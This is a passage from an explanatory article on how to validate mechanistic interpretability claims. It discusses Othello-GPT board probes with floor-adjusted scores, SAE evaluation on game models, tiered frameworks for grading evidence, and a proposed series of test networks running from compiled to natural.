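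The new analysis concerns what enters the MLP, so much of the original explanation still holds, including the finding that the outputs are sums of waves at a few frequencies. But researchers had carried out successful ablations, fits and predictions on this tiny network while still disagreeing about one of its main steps.

### Board games

*Emergent World Representations* introduced another partly known case in 2022. The researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs by trapping them between their own. The network's input never includes the board, but the moves determine what is on every square. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and found that they learned similar representations of the board.

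A tester can use the board to score SAEs. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) did this in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, for an Othello model and for a chess model that chooses a legal move 99.8% of the time. For each property of the board, such as a knight on f3, they found the SAE latent that detected it best and computed its F1 score, then averaged these scores. They also tried to reconstruct whole boards from latents that were right at least 95% of the time. They acknowledge that both measures depend on which properties researchers think of. A latent for some other property that the network uses would not improve either measure.

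There is also a more basic limitation. The tester knows the true state of the board but not whether the network computes it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how well someone could guess the board from simpler information. Knowing who placed each disc, but never working out any flips, is enough to get 80% of squares right. Garg calls this the floor, and the best possible score the ceiling, and measures a probe by

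(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A linear probe that labelled squares black, white or empty scored 74% against a floor of 80%, or (0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.3 after adjusting for the floor, so its accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks flips. When the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, a linear probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, which is strong evidence that the network contains information about flips. The floor serves a similar purpose to a null control.

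Even then, the network may not use the board as a player would. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, cite work by Vafa and others on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version could accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that led to the same board. In the version trained on random games, which Cao and colleagues studied, the chance of an illegal move stayed low but rose to 7.1% late in the game.

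Cao and colleagues also used the rules to test SAEs. They fed illegal moves into the network and tried to detect them, without labels, from how much the activations changed between turns. The AUROC was about 0.68 using the activations themselves and about 0.75 using the best SAE. This is a modest success for SAEs on a task with known answers, but the higher figure is the best result from eight designs.

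### Grading the evidence

One test rarely settles whether an explanation is right, so some researchers have proposed ways to grade all the evidence for it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different). A probe that can read the state of a game board from a network's activations supports a claim of association, but a researcher has to intervene to claim that the network uses that information.

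Mechanistic Validity, an online framework, places claims in tiers according to five kinds of validity. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* rejects a single score, such as 0.73, because it would imply more precision than the evidence supports. For the top tier, "Validated (within scope)", Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5* requires researchers to characterise every component, trace the flow of information from end to end, and confirm a new quantitative prediction that they stated beforehand. They must also find conditions just outside the declared scope where the mechanism fails.

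These rules require fresh data and a declared range, as engineers do, but they also require completeness. An engineer can validate a simulation of the rod without accounting for every atom, as long as the simulated temperature is accurate enough. Similarly, a partial circuit could be enough to repair the assistant.

The framework's main example for the top tier is the modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Whether it belongs there depends on the claim's wording. The claim that the network adds using waves at a few frequencies has held up well, but the claim that it adds the two angles before the MLP has not. For the name-completion circuit in GPT-2 small, Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the causal evidence as only suggestive and lists specificity among the weakest points.

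Checklists have limits too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) describes a tool that uses a language model to check whether a written explanation contains evidence for each item on a list. The tool can catch an omission, such as a missing ablation, but not a badly executed ablation.

Planted tests are valuable, but a high score on them can't replace controls, baselines and fresh data. Testers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned through ordinary training. They can force it to use a particular algorithm, but the resulting network may not be realistic. Researchers can improve a model's mathematics by raising its score on a good set of mathematics problems, but raising a method's score on InterpBench could instead fit the method to the peculiarities of planted networks.

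### A series from compiled to natural networks

One suggestion, though not an established practice, is to test a method on a series of increasingly natural networks that do the same task and report how its score changes.

| Network | What the tester knows |
|---|---|
| Compiled | The algorithm and where each step happens |
| Compiled, then compressed | The original algorithm, though compression may have changed how the network stores its variables |
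| Trained to follow a planted circuit | Which components should matter, as far as checks confirm it |
| Trained only on the task | At most, an algorithm that researchers have reconstructed |
| Pretrained language model | How it behaves, and perhaps a proposed circuit |

The tester needs a score that works at every stage. AUROC does not, because it requires known edges, and faithfulness can misrank circuits. The best score might be the share of new interventions whose effects the explanation predicts correctly, provided the tester uses the same kinds of intervention each time.

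The series resembles grid refinement, but it lacks the theory that lets an engineer estimate the remaining error. Nobody has a measure like grid spacing for how far a planted network is from a natural one, and a language model isn't the limit that the series approaches. If a method scored 95%, 90%, 85% and 80% on the first four networks, its score on the fifth could be 75% or 30%.

The networks may also change abruptly. When Zhong and colleagues moved gradually from constant to ordinary attention, their measures switched sharply from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute what those measures detect, but the switch is a reason not to interpolate smoothly between a few scores.

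The tester could still learn something by changing one property at a time. For example, they could keep the planted circuit fixed and add more tasks to the network. If the method's score dropped from 90% to 40%, they would have good reason to suspect that it works poorly on components that serve several tasks. They could then look for such components in a language model before using the method there.
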